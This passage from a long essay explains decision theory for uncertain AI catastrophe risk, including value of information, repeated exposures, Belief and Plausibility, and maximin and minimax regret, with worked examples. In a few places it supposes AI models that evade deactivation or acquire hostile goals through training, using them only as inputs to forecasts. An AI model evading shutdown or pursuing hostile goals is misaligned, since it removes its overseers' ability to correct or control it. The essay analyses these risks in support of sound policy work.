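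Using the posterior mean can also change the ranking, which the donor needs when some estimates are more reliable than others. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has used a rough version of this adjustment. According to titotal, it cut its estimate for deworming programmes by a factor of about eight because the estimate relied heavily on a single trial. titotal found no similar adjustment in published estimates of existential risk, although Carlsmith had already allowed for some general doubt.

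This remedy needs a prior, which is hard to establish for existential risks. Gelman and two colleagues proposed estimating the prior from the whole set of estimates, a method called hierarchical Bayes. If charity estimates vary far more than their known errors can explain, the remaining variation must reflect real differences between charities. But nobody knows the size of the errors in estimates of existential threats, so the same wide spread could come from very different risks or very bad guesses. Jim Buhler, another of titotal's readers, argued that people know roughly what to expect from a new global health project but have no such expectation that covers both global health and existential risk. Without one, it is unclear how far the curse should lead us to lower estimates for existential risk relative to those for global health.

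A new estimate made after the selection avoids the need for a prior over all the options. The donor could pay a new team to evaluate only the winning project, without telling it the first result, and use only the new figure. If the new team's errors average zero and are independent of the errors in the first estimates, its estimate of the winner will be unbiased. This works well for a charity that can run another trial. With AI catastrophe, a new team would have to read many of the same arguments and would have no outcomes to measure, so its estimate might still need shrinking.

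Averaging several models reduces the errors themselves. If a donor averages three models with independent errors of equal size for each of three equally good options, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.49 standard deviations. As with pooled forecasts, averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the models share. The benefit is also lost if the donor keeps only the most alarming of several models for each threat, because that again selects the highest estimate.

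Some of titotal's readers suggested spreading money over several threats instead of funding only the one with the highest estimate. The curse alone does not justify this, because if every dollar does the same amount of good, the whole budget should still go to the option with the highest posterior mean. Spreading the money makes sense if the first dollars spent on a threat do more good than later ones, which is likely when a field is small. One reader, simon, gave another reason: a funder known to pay for whatever has the highest estimate gives applicants an incentive to inflate their estimates.

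## Deciding whether uncertainty about the probability matters

After making all these corrections, a forecaster might put the risk at 1% but still suspect that better evidence would change the estimate to 0% or 2%. This doubt about the probability itself is *second-order uncertainty*. People can ignore it in many one-off decisions, but it matters when they can learn more before acting, face the same danger repeatedly, or can reverse a decision later.

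### When only the average counts

Suppose a catastrophe would cost a government 100 units, and the government must decide now, once and for all, whether to pay for a precaution that removes the risk. The right choice is the same whether the government knows that the probability of catastrophe is 1% or thinks it is equally likely to be 0% or 2%.

To prove this, let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, and let an option be worth *a* if the catastrophe happens and *b* if it doesn't. The option's expected value is

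*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* = *b* + *p* × (*a* − *b*).

If *p* is uncertain, averaging over its possible values gives

*b* + (average of *p*) × (*a* − *b*).

Only the average of *p* remains, and it is 1% in both versions. The expected loss without the precaution is 1 unit either way, so the precaution is worth buying if it costs less than that. The values *a* and *b* can include any extra weight the government gives to terrible outcomes, so the result also holds for a risk-averse government.

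Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, drew the same conclusion using the example of nuclear power plants. A person who must decide without further information has to use the mean of the possible probabilities, not the median.

*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) applies the result to the search for Osama bin Laden. In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers estimated the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ranged from as low as 30% or 40% up to 95%. Obama found the numbers confusing and settled on 50%. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that if 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% seemed equally credible, he should instead have acted on their average, 69%.

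They extend this to vague words. If an intelligence report calls an event "remote", and a reader takes that to mean anything from 0% to 10%, the reader should act on 5%. For human extinction caused by AI, that would be about 13 times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. But the midpoint is right only if every value in the range is equally likely. That assumption causes the same problem here as in choosing a fallback. To get a single probability from a range, someone must first judge how credible its different parts are.

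Most people still prefer known odds. Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that they would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. Someone who pays more for the known urn in both bets acts as though red and black each had less than a 50% chance in the other urn, which is impossible. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a fallacy. They add that people who adjust probabilities to be safe lower their estimate for a hoped-for success but raise it for a feared attack. Friedman and Zeckhauser think people should express caution through the value they give each outcome and leave the probabilities unchanged.

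### Learning before acting

The proof assumes that the government can't learn anything before it decides. Suppose the precaution costs 1.5 units. At an average risk of 1% it isn't worth buying, because the expected loss is only 1. Now suppose a study could reveal whether the risk is 0% or 2%. If it is 0%, the government saves its money, as it would have done anyway. If it is 2%, the expected loss is 2, and buying the precaution saves 0.5. There is an even chance of that result, so the study is worth

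0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units.

This is the *value of information*. It would be zero if the government already knew the risk was 1%, so the two versions of the problem now call for different actions.

| Cost of the precaution | Expected cost without the study | Expected cost with the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
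| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The study is most valuable when the government is nearly indifferent between buying the precaution and not buying it. If the precaution costs 3 units, the study is worthless, because the government wouldn't buy the precaution even at a risk of 2%. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* makes this point against official guidance that urges analysts to describe their uncertainty about probabilities, since such descriptions often have no value of information.

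Howard adds that learning whether the event will happen is always worth at least as much as learning its probability. In the example where the precaution costs 1.5 units, a government that knew in advance whether the catastrophe would happen would pay for the precaution only 1% of the time. Its expected cost would fall from 1 unit to 0.015, making this knowledge worth 0.985 units, about four times as much as the study.

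Waiting for a study can also be dangerous. If a tenth of the total risk comes before the results arrive, the study's value drops from 0.25 to 0.15, and if a quarter does, the value drops to zero.

Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore want analysts to report how far an estimate might move within a set time, which they call its *responsiveness*. Their three invented forecasts each start from a 70% chance that bin Laden is in Abbottabad. The last column is based on the assumption that a successful raid would gain as much as a failed one would lose, so a raid is worthwhile if the chance that he is there is above 50%.

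| What analysts might believe a month later | Gain from waiting, as a share of a success |
|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely | 0 |
| 80% (three chances in four), 50% (one in five) or 0% (one in twenty) | 5% |
| 70% (one chance in two), 100% (35 in 100) or 0% (15 in 100) | 15% |

The possible later estimates must average 70% in every row, because analysts who expected their estimate to rise should already have raised it. But waiting has no value in the top row, where Obama would order the raid whatever he learned.

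Forecasts of AI catastrophe may be closer to the top row than their wide spread suggests. Participants in the 2023 study identified questions due to be answered by 2030, but one of the best of these would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* likewise argues that there is little evidence that could change anyone's beliefs about this risk in either direction.

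Some research on the risk can still be worthwhile, because a result that leaves two groups far apart may raise one group's estimate enough to justify a precaution. For the sceptics, though, the gain from waiting could be small. They gave a 1% chance to a finding about AI models' ability to evade deactivation that would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. With a loss of 100 units and a precaution costing 0.5, learning the answer would be worth 1% × (1 − 0.5) = 0.005 units, a hundredth of the precaution's cost.

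### Facing the same danger repeatedly

Suppose that a society takes the same risk ten times. If each exposure has a known 1% chance of disaster, independent of the others, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the activity always causes disaster and a 99% chance that it never does. A single exposure still has a 1% risk, but ten exposures also have a total risk of only 1%, because surviving the first shows that the activity is safe.

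| Probability of disaster at each exposure | 1 exposure | 10 exposures | 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Either 0% or 2%, equally likely | 1% | 9.1% | 43% |
| Either 0% or 100%, with a 1% chance of 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Howard shows that the chance of a given number of events in *n* trials depends on the first *n* moments of the distribution of *p*, the probability of the event in each trial. These moments describe the distribution's average, spread and shape. A small spread has little effect over ten trials but a considerable effect over a hundred.

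*AI Survival Stories* gives an example in which an oversight system with a constant 0.1% chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing within a thousand years. If the yearly chance is instead equally likely to be 0% or 0.2%, the chance of failing within a thousand years falls to 43%.

Uncertainty about the probability of a disaster lowers the chance of at least one over repeated trials, but it can raise the chance of many. *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities* (Myers, 1993) simulates a language program that applies 100 rules in a row, gaining a point for each success and losing one for each failure. If the chance of success is known to be 50%, the scores cluster around zero. If it is equally likely to be 25% or 75% for the whole run, the average score is still zero, but the scores cluster around −50 and +50. If any score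 below −30 counted as a catastrophe, this uncertainty would raise the probability of catastrophe from about 0.1% to about 49%.

Myers was answering the computer scientist Peter Cheeseman, who had written that a single probability and a full distribution always lead to the same decision. Cheeseman is right about a single trial, and about repeated trials if the unknown probability changes at random each time, because the 25% and the 75% then average out within each run. The spread matters only if the same unknown fact affects every trial.

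It is unclear whether the risks from different AI models are independent or share a cause. Suppose a company releases ten models, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks come from unrelated accidents, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%. If they all depend on whether the company's training method produces hostile goals, that chance could be much closer to 1%. However, a hostile but weak model might do no harm, so the safe release of early models would be only weak evidence about the safety of later, more capable ones.

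The distinction also affects what a precaution achieves. If the exposures are independent, protecting people during one release removes that release's 1% chance of disaster. If disaster is either certain or impossible, the same protection only postpones any disaster until the next release, unless the company learns something from the protected release.

### Shaky probabilities and reversible measures

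A probability is *resilient* if new evidence would barely change it. Suppose two officials both put the chance of an accident at 1%, but one has evidence equivalent to 1 accident in 100 trials and the other has evidence equivalent to 100 accidents in 10,000. Both then learn of another trial that ended in an accident. The first official's estimate rises to 2 in 101, or about 2%, while the second's becomes 101 in 10,001, which is still about 1%.

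Howard found the same effect in a numerical example about nuclear power. When the probability of failure is low but uncertain, one plant's failure can greatly increase the probability that another plant in the group will fail. In the earlier case of an even chance of 0% or 2%, a single failure rules out 0% and raises the estimate from 1% to 2%. Someone certain that the probability is 1% would see the same failure as bad luck and keep the estimate at 1%.

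People with uncertain estimates therefore have more reason to pay for measures they can reverse. Suppose the government can choose between two restrictions on AI, each of which removes the risk while in force. A permanent restriction costs 0.9 units. A temporary one costs 1.1 if the government keeps it throughout, but 0.3 if the government lifts it early because the risk turns out to be zero.

| | Permanent restriction | Temporary restriction |
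|---|---|---|
| Risk known to be 1% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Risk equally likely to be 0% or 2%, with the answer arriving early | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.7 |

If the probability is known to be 1%, the government should choose the permanent restriction, because it will never have a reason to lift the temporary one. The temporary restriction is better if the 1% estimate is uncertain, but this advantage disappears if no evidence arrives, or if lobbying keeps the restriction in force after evidence shows it is unnecessary. Doing nothing can also be hard to reverse. For example, a developer cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

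### Three meanings of confidence

An estimate can be shaky in one respect and firm in another. In a later paper, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser separate three things that people mean when they express confidence in a probability:

- *Reliability of available evidence* is how far the estimate depends on evidence about the case, as opposed to the analyst's prior assumptions.
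- *Range of reasonable opinion* is how widely sensible people could differ about the right probability.
- *Responsiveness to new information* is how much the analyst expects further study to change the estimate, given the time and money available.

How high a probability is, how much evidence supports it, whether experts agree on it, and how much further study would change it are separate questions. An analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning may have studied the race closely or may know nothing about it. Climate scientists can run detailed simulations and still disagree because they use different models. Estimates of whether the United States and China will go to war by 2030 rely heavily on speculation, but a few more months of study probably wouldn't change them. Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI have much in common with these war estimates.

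Only responsiveness matters directly to someone maximizing expected utility in a single decision. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the other two matter for ethical and political reasons, because many people think governments should not cause harm without solid evidence and broad agreement. A court excludes hearsay, for example, even if it would make the jury surer of the defendant's guilt.

They compare the Abbottabad raid with President Bush's 2007 decision not to bomb a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Analysts were surer about the reactor than they later were about bin Laden, and they agreed more. But the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, so Bush could wait for more information. By spring 2011, Obama's analysts had run out of ways to learn more about the compound, and delay gave its occupants more time to notice that someone was watching. The comparison doesn't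 isolate responsiveness, though, because Bush also cited low confidence in a Syrian weapons programme as a reason not to bomb. His policy required evidence of an imminent threat.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether such distinctions affect judgment by giving 223 national security officials three invented cases: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. They randomly varied the probability by 15 percentage points and separately varied the three kinds of confidence. Varying each kind changed some of the officials' answers. The table shows the officials' average agreement, on a seven-point scale, that decision makers should gather more information first.

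| | New information could change the estimate | New information is unlikely to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree substantially | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Disagreement among the analysts made the officials noticeably keener to wait when new information was unlikely to help, but made no clear difference when it could help. Friedman and Zeckhauser treat this as a sensible two-step rule, but in expected-value terms there is little to gain by waiting for information that won't change the estimate. The officials may have hoped that the analysts would come to agree, or may have wanted political cover. A government facing a persistent split over AI could likewise wait for agreement that never comes.

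In a second experiment, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and rated their own confidence in all three senses. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and their ratings differed in consistent ways from one question to another. So untrained people can tell the three senses apart, though the experiment did not test whether their ratings were accurate.

### Belief and Plausibility

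Lohn argues in a May 2026 brief that one number cannot convey both what an expert knows and what the expert doesn't know. Lohn proposes also reporting two quantities from *evidence theory*, a branch of mathematics that keeps ignorance separate from randomness. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. *Plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

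If a die has one side with a star, two blank sides and three unseen sides, the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6.

Lohn writes such a state of knowledge as three numbers that add up to one: certainty for the outcome (*C*), certainty against it (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). For the die, they are

[*C*, *N*, *I*] = [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and Lohn calculates the probability as *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*), which here is 1/3.

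The same probability can therefore describe very different states of knowledge. An expert who says 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], which includes no ignorance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which is almost all ignorance. Two experts with equally strong evidence for catastrophe can also give very different probabilities. Lohn illustrates this with the initial medians of the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 study, which were 0.1% and 25%.

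| | *C* (Belief) | *N* | *I* | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 99.85% | 25% |

Here the groups agree on the evidence for catastrophe and differ only on the evidence against it. Nobody asked the groups for these numbers, and Lohn thinks the real groups probably differed on both kinds of evidence. The concerned group found it worrying that more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics stressed that large changes tend to be slow.

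Lohn's formula for probability also contains an assumption about ignorance. Suppose *r* is the probability of catastrophe in the part of the question about which an expert knows nothing. The total is then

*C* + *I* × *r*.

This resembles the correction for argument failure, with ignorance in place of the chance of failure and *r* as the fallback probability. Dividing *C* by *C* + *N* has the same effect as setting *r* to the probability suggested by the known evidence. That may be reasonable for a die, but the concerned group's known evidence in this example is only 0.2% of the total. If *r* were 1% for both groups, the concerned group's probability would be 1.05% and the sceptics' 0.55%. The gap would shrink from a factor of 250 to about two, so nearly all of the original gap came from how the formula handled ignorance.

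### Combining two experts

Lohn's next example has two experts who put catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If the rest of each expert's belief counts as certainty against catastrophe, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. To combine them, Lohn multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- Both oppose it: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
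- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

*Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance, while *Dempster's rule* removes it and divides the remaining weights by their total, 0.71. The result also depends on whether the experts' other 85% and 80% represent certainty or ignorance.

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty against catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
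| Certainty against catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |

Dempster's 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats each figure as independent evidence against catastrophe. That is reasonable if both experts started at 50% and the evidence lowered their estimates, but they might have started much lower. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% estimate that one country will attack another. One learns of secret arms imports and goes up to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and goes up to 40%. If they shared what they knew, both would go higher still. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' theorem gives about 84%, whereas Dempster's rule applied to 30% and 40% gives 22%.

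Lohn recommends *logarithmic pooling* for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. It gives a result between their estimates. With no ignorance, it is the same as the geometric mean of odds and gives 17.4% for the two experts. This method probably suits AI forecasters better, because they mostly draw on the same literature.

Lohn acknowledges that having several rules that give different answers is an important shortcoming, and that some cases produce paradoxes. For example, suppose one expert assigns 99% to extinction and 1% to a collapse of civilization, while another assigns 99% to no disaster and 1% to a collapse. Dempster's rule makes a collapse certain because it is the only outcome both consider possible. Yager's rule assigns 99.99% to ignorance.

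### Turning Belief and Plausibility into a choice

The brief's main recommendation is a modest one, that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn accepts that the answers would still be attempts to quantify something unknowable. They might be less accurate than probabilities, which forecasters have practised estimating, or more accurate if people find it easier to judge the reliability of evidence. Lohn cares more about clear communication than accuracy, and notes that even the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the method, considers it a rich language for describing evidence. According to Lohn, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, by the same researchers as the 2023 study, also calls for more weight on alternative frameworks.

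Bayesians object that a decision still requires a single number. A precaution that costs 1.5 units and prevents a loss of 100 is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above 1.5%. In Lohn's example, the sceptics have a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of about 50%, so a government would take the precaution if it acted on Plausibility but not if it acted on Belief. Lohn warns that ignorance about AI may produce alarmingly large Plausibility figures that lead to more aggressive policy. A high Plausibility may reflect only a lack of evidence against catastrophe, so reading it as a probability would be a mistake.

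The extra questions are still useful despite the objection. If experts disagree mainly about the evidence against catastrophe, a government can commission research on safeguards instead of asking for more accounts of how AI might kill people. But to decide whether to buy the precaution, the government must also decide how much weight to give the ignorance. It can choose a value for *r* or adopt a decision rule that doesn't rely on a single probability estimate.

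## Choosing when no single probability can be trusted

A government may be able to defend a range of probabilities for AI catastrophe but no single number in it. If the range is 0.1% to 5%, calculating an average requires weights for the values in the range, and there may not be enough evidence to choose them. Several decision rules use the range without weights, and some of them can also explain the preference for known odds that Ellsberg described.

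### Ellsberg's urn

Another of Ellsberg's urns holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people choose red when offered a bet on red or a bet on black. When the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies red is more likely. But yellow wins either bet in the second choice, so preferring "black or yellow" implies black is more likely than red.

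Economists call unknown odds *ambiguity* and a preference for known odds *ambiguity aversion*. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that many people facing ambiguity act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates, even though they don't expect the worst.

*Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reports that later experiments found ambiguity aversion in executives, trade union leaders and actuaries as well as students. But people often like unknown odds when they have a small chance of winning, because the true chance might be higher, and dislike them when they face a small chance of a loss, such as an AI catastrophe.

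The aversion is also far from universal. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed how 154 people divided money among three assets, two of which had unknown chances of paying out. They found that the average aversion was mild. A model with a range of probabilities better fitted the choices of 43% of the participants, and a model with a single probability better fitted the choices of 45%.

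Ambiguity aversion is common, but it can still be a mistake. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued that someone who prefers both known bets to the ambiguous ones should also prefer a coin flip between the known bets to a coin flip between the ambiguous bets. Yet each coin flip gives exactly a 50% chance of $100, whichever ball is drawn. Defenders of ambiguity aversion can reply that the coin flip removes the ambiguity, so a person can dislike each ambiguous bet alone without objecting to the combination.

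### How argument failure produces a range

Suppose an argument puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and has a 10% chance of failing. If the forecaster has no view at all about the fallback probability, it could be anything from 0% to 100%. The correction formula then gives

- at the lowest, 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 0% = 0.09%;
- at the highest, 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.09%.

A range like this, used instead of a single number to represent someone's belief, is called an *imprecise probability*. It is ten percentage points wide, the same as the chance of failure. A forecaster with even a partial view of the fallback can narrow it considerably. For example, if the forecaster accepts the fallbacks of 0.64% to 15% from the earlier comparison of safeguards, the range shrinks to between 0.15% and 1.6%.

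A range of probabilities is precise enough for some decisions. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, the range of 0.09% to 10.09% implies an expected loss between 0.9 and 100.9. A fully effective precaution is worth buying at every probability in the range if it costs 0.5, and at none of them if it costs 150. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set. If the precaution costs between 0.9 and 100.9, it is worth buying at some probabilities in the range but not at others, so the government needs a further rule.

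### One precaution under four rules

Suppose a catastrophe costs 1,000, its probability lies between 0.1% and 5%, and a precaution that removes the risk costs 10. Someone with a single probability would buy the precaution if that probability was above 1%, but the range includes values on both sides of 1%.

| | Expected loss at 0.1% | Expected loss at 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 1 | 50 | 40 |
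| Precaution | 10 | 10 | 9 |

*Maximin expected utility* ranks options by their expected value, calculating each option's value with the probability in the range that is least favourable to it. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from a set of assumptions about rational preferences in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989). It gives the usual choices in Ellsberg's experiment, since a bet on black could have no chance of winning and a bet on "red or yellow" might have only a one in three chance. In the precaution example, the worst expected loss is 50 without the precaution and 10 with it, so the rule favours the precaution.

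The *weighted rule*, which economists call α-maxmin, averages the worst and best cases. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) favours it partly because it needs no probability distribution over the range. If the worst case has weight *w*, doing nothing has a score of

50*w* + 1 × (1 − *w*) = 1 + 49*w*.

This is above 10, the cost of the precaution, when *w* is greater than 9/49, or about 18%, so a government has to be quite optimistic to reject the precaution. Ellsberg suggested a variant that averages the worst case with a best estimate instead of the best case. If the best estimate is 0.5%, which implies a loss of 5, the precaution is better under this variant unless the best estimate has a weight above 89%.

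*Minimax regret* chooses the option with the smallest maximum *regret*, which is the difference between an option's loss and the smallest loss available at the same probability. If the probability is 5%, doing nothing loses 50 and the precaution costs 10, so doing nothing has a regret of 40. If the probability is 0.1%, doing nothing loses only 1 and the precaution still costs 10, so the precaution has a regret of 9. This rule also chooses the precaution, because its maximum regret is 9, compared with 40 for doing nothing.

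Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives a version for decisions that allow partial measures. Minimax regret then adopts the precaution to the extent of

40 ÷ (40 + 9) ≈ 82%,

which limits the maximum regret to about 7.3. Maximin would still adopt it fully. The calculation assumes that 82% of the precaution removes 82% of the risk. That might be true of inspections spread across many similar laboratories, but not of a rule that leaves one dangerous system uncontrolled.

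### Looking for an option that is good enough

*Robust satisficing* does not look for the best option. It sets a standard for a good enough outcome and chooses the option that meets the standard under the widest set of circumstances, as Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, put it. One version, *info-gap decision theory*, starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before an option fails the standard. For losses, the formula in Ben-Haim's lecture notes becomes

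robustness = (largest acceptable loss − estimated loss) ÷ error scale.

Suppose the best estimate of the probability is 0.5%, so doing nothing has an estimated loss of 5, and let the error scale also be 5. If the largest acceptable loss is 20, doing nothing has a robustness of 3, which means it remains acceptable until the probability exceeds 2%. The precaution always has a loss of 10, so it is acceptable at any probability and ranks higher. Lowering the largest acceptable loss to 8 reverses the ranking, so a stricter standard can favour the riskier option. The precaution is then never acceptable, while doing nothing is acceptable at probabilities up to 0.8%.

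*Robust Decision Making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organization RAND, explores many possible futures instead of starting from one estimate. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, illustrate it with a study of climate policy by David Robalino and Lempert:

1. The analysts built a computer model of how people's energy choices affect the economy, and chose three policies to compare: a carbon tax, technology subsidies, or both.
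2. They used theory and data to limit each uncertain input to a plausible range, then searched for a representative set of combinations and found 1,611.
3. They varied the five inputs that mattered most, held the others at their averages, and calculated each policy's regret in every resulting scenario.
4. They looked for policies with low regret across the scenarios and checked the remaining combinations for counterexamples.

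The study identified conditions in which combining taxes and subsidies could work better than a tax alone, such as when people could learn about a new technology by adopting it. It also mapped which policy would be better at different probabilities of severe climate damage. Decision makers can therefore use the method to find which assumptions they need to settle, even if they never agree on a final rule. An AI version would be harder to build, because nobody has a tested model of how advanced AI would lead to catastrophe.

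### The probability hidden in each rule

When the cost of the precaution is certain, some of these rules are equivalent to acting on a single probability. Maximin uses 5%, so it justifies spending up to 50 on the precaution. Minimax regret uses 2.55%, the midpoint of the range, so it justifies spending up to 25.5. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) derives the same midpoint result for a choice between a policy with a known value and one whose value is known only within a range. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and the economy, also describes minimax regret as the less conservative rule.

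The weighted rule uses a probability between 0.1% and 5%, depending on the weight. With equal weights, it also uses 2.55%, as maximin would if the range were 0.1% to 2.55%. As Machina and Siniscalchi explain, someone's choices alone may therefore not show whether they are cautious or merely consider a wider range of probabilities.

As Bayesians would expect, a government that adopts one of these rules still acts on a single probability. A Bayesian would arrive at that number by judging how likely each part of the range is, whereas a government following minimax regret uses the midpoint even if nearly all the evidence favours the lower end.

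### What changes if the precaution can backfire

So far the precaution has had a known cost of 10. Now suppose that it may backfire, for example by moving AI development to less careful organizations, and could cost anything from 10 to 70. Assume that any cost in this range can be combined with any probability of catastrophe between 0.1% and 5%.

| | Smallest expected loss | Largest expected loss | Largest regret |
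|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 1 | 50 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| Precaution | 10 | 70 | 70 − 1 = 69 |

The precaution is now the worse choice under maximin, minimax regret and the weighted rule. Under maximin, this is because its worst case is 70, compared with 50 without it. Under the weighted rule, it is worse at any weight because its worst case and best case are both worse. If partial measures are possible, minimax regret still recommends taking 40/109 of the precaution, or about 37%.

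Under robust satisficing, the choice depends on how one measures the "widest set of circumstances". If the largest acceptable loss is 20, doing nothing is good enough in the lowest 39% of the probability range, and the precaution is good enough in the lowest 17% of the cost range. Comparing those shares favours doing nothing, but a different measure could favour the precaution.

The danger from AI is the same in both tables. Adding one harm reversed the decision because these rules tend to favour the option with the smaller worst-case loss. Maximin does so by definition. With independent ranges like these, minimax regret chooses the option whose range has the lower midpoint, and a larger worst-case loss raises the midpoint. Minimax regret rejects the precaution once its largest possible loss exceeds 41, while maximin accepts it up to 50.

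Caution about uncertainty therefore favours precaution only when inaction has the larger potential harm, as appears to be the case in some climate research. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compared policies across 100 model structures. Minimizing regret led to faster emissions cuts than averaging the models did, because uncertainty about climate damage and future growth increased the regret from cutting too little. With AI, people disagree about whether action or inaction has the worse worst case, and choosing one of these rules cannot settle that.

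### Plans that people later abandon

Ellsberg's urn also supplies the main objection to maximin and similar rules, which is *dynamic inconsistency*: a person can make the best plan by the rule's own standard and then refuse to carry it out. Suppose someone will win $100 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, they will learn this and then choose whether to bet on red or black. The case develops as follows:

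1. Before the draw, planning to bet on black guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, because both black and yellow win. Planning to bet on red guarantees only 1/3. Maximin recommends the plan with black.
2. The person learns that the ball is not yellow. The chance that it is red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance that it is black is between 0 and 2/3. Maximin now recommends red.
3. Someone who foresees this switch will value the whole gamble at only 1/3. If offered a simple 50% chance of $100 instead, they will take it, although the original plan was worth 2/3.

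This person would be better off without the information about yellow, and might pay to avoid it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, regard such behaviour as absurd. They show that people with these preferences may also let sunk costs affect later choices. They think Ellsberg's subjects are misapplying a habit that is sensible in ordinary life, where an opponent who knows the odds may have rigged them.

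In reply, Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* argues that nobody can fully have three attractive properties at once: freedom to hold any attitude to ambiguity, ignoring past options that are no longer available, and keeping to earlier plans. Giving up part of one is a trade-off, not necessarily an error. Siniscalchi also denies that the person in the example dislikes information as such, because they would have no reason to avoid it if they could commit themselves to betting on black.

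A government sometimes has such a means, because it can pass a law that fixes in advance how it will respond to a safety test. That may be unwise if the test reveals something lawmakers did not anticipate. Another reply is to allow only sets of probabilities that keep plans consistent for a particular sequence of decisions. For example, if a coin toss determines which pair of Ellsberg's bets a person faces, the toss reveals nothing about the urn, and the person can prefer known odds without changing plans. This restriction excludes the yellow-ball case above, so it avoids the inconsistency by limiting which beliefs people may have.

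The objection is serious for AI policy because governments will make many decisions as evidence arrives, and a rule that can give them reason to avoid safety tests is a poor guide to a long programme of testing. Al-Najjar and Weinstein do not extend their criticism to minimax regret, but that rule has a different flaw because its choice between two options can depend on a third option that nobody would choose.

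In the original example, where the precaution costs exactly 10, suppose the government could also subsidize rapid AI development. The subsidy would gain 35 if the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% and lose 100 if it is 5%. The largest regret becomes 40 for doing nothing, 45 for the precaution and 90 for the subsidy. Adding the subsidy therefore changes the rule's recommendation from the precaution to doing nothing, even though the rule does not recommend the subsidy itself.

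### Where the range is cut off

Maximin depends only on the end of the range that is worst for each option, so it is extremely sensitive to where someone sets the limits of the plausible values. In the case where the precaution could cost up to 70, raising the highest probability of catastrophe from 5% to 8% increases the largest expected loss from doing nothing to 80, so maximin again selects the precaution. Minimax regret also selects it, because its largest regret is 69, compared with 70 for doing nothing. The range of 0.09% to 10.09%, which came from having no view about the fallback, would have the same effect.

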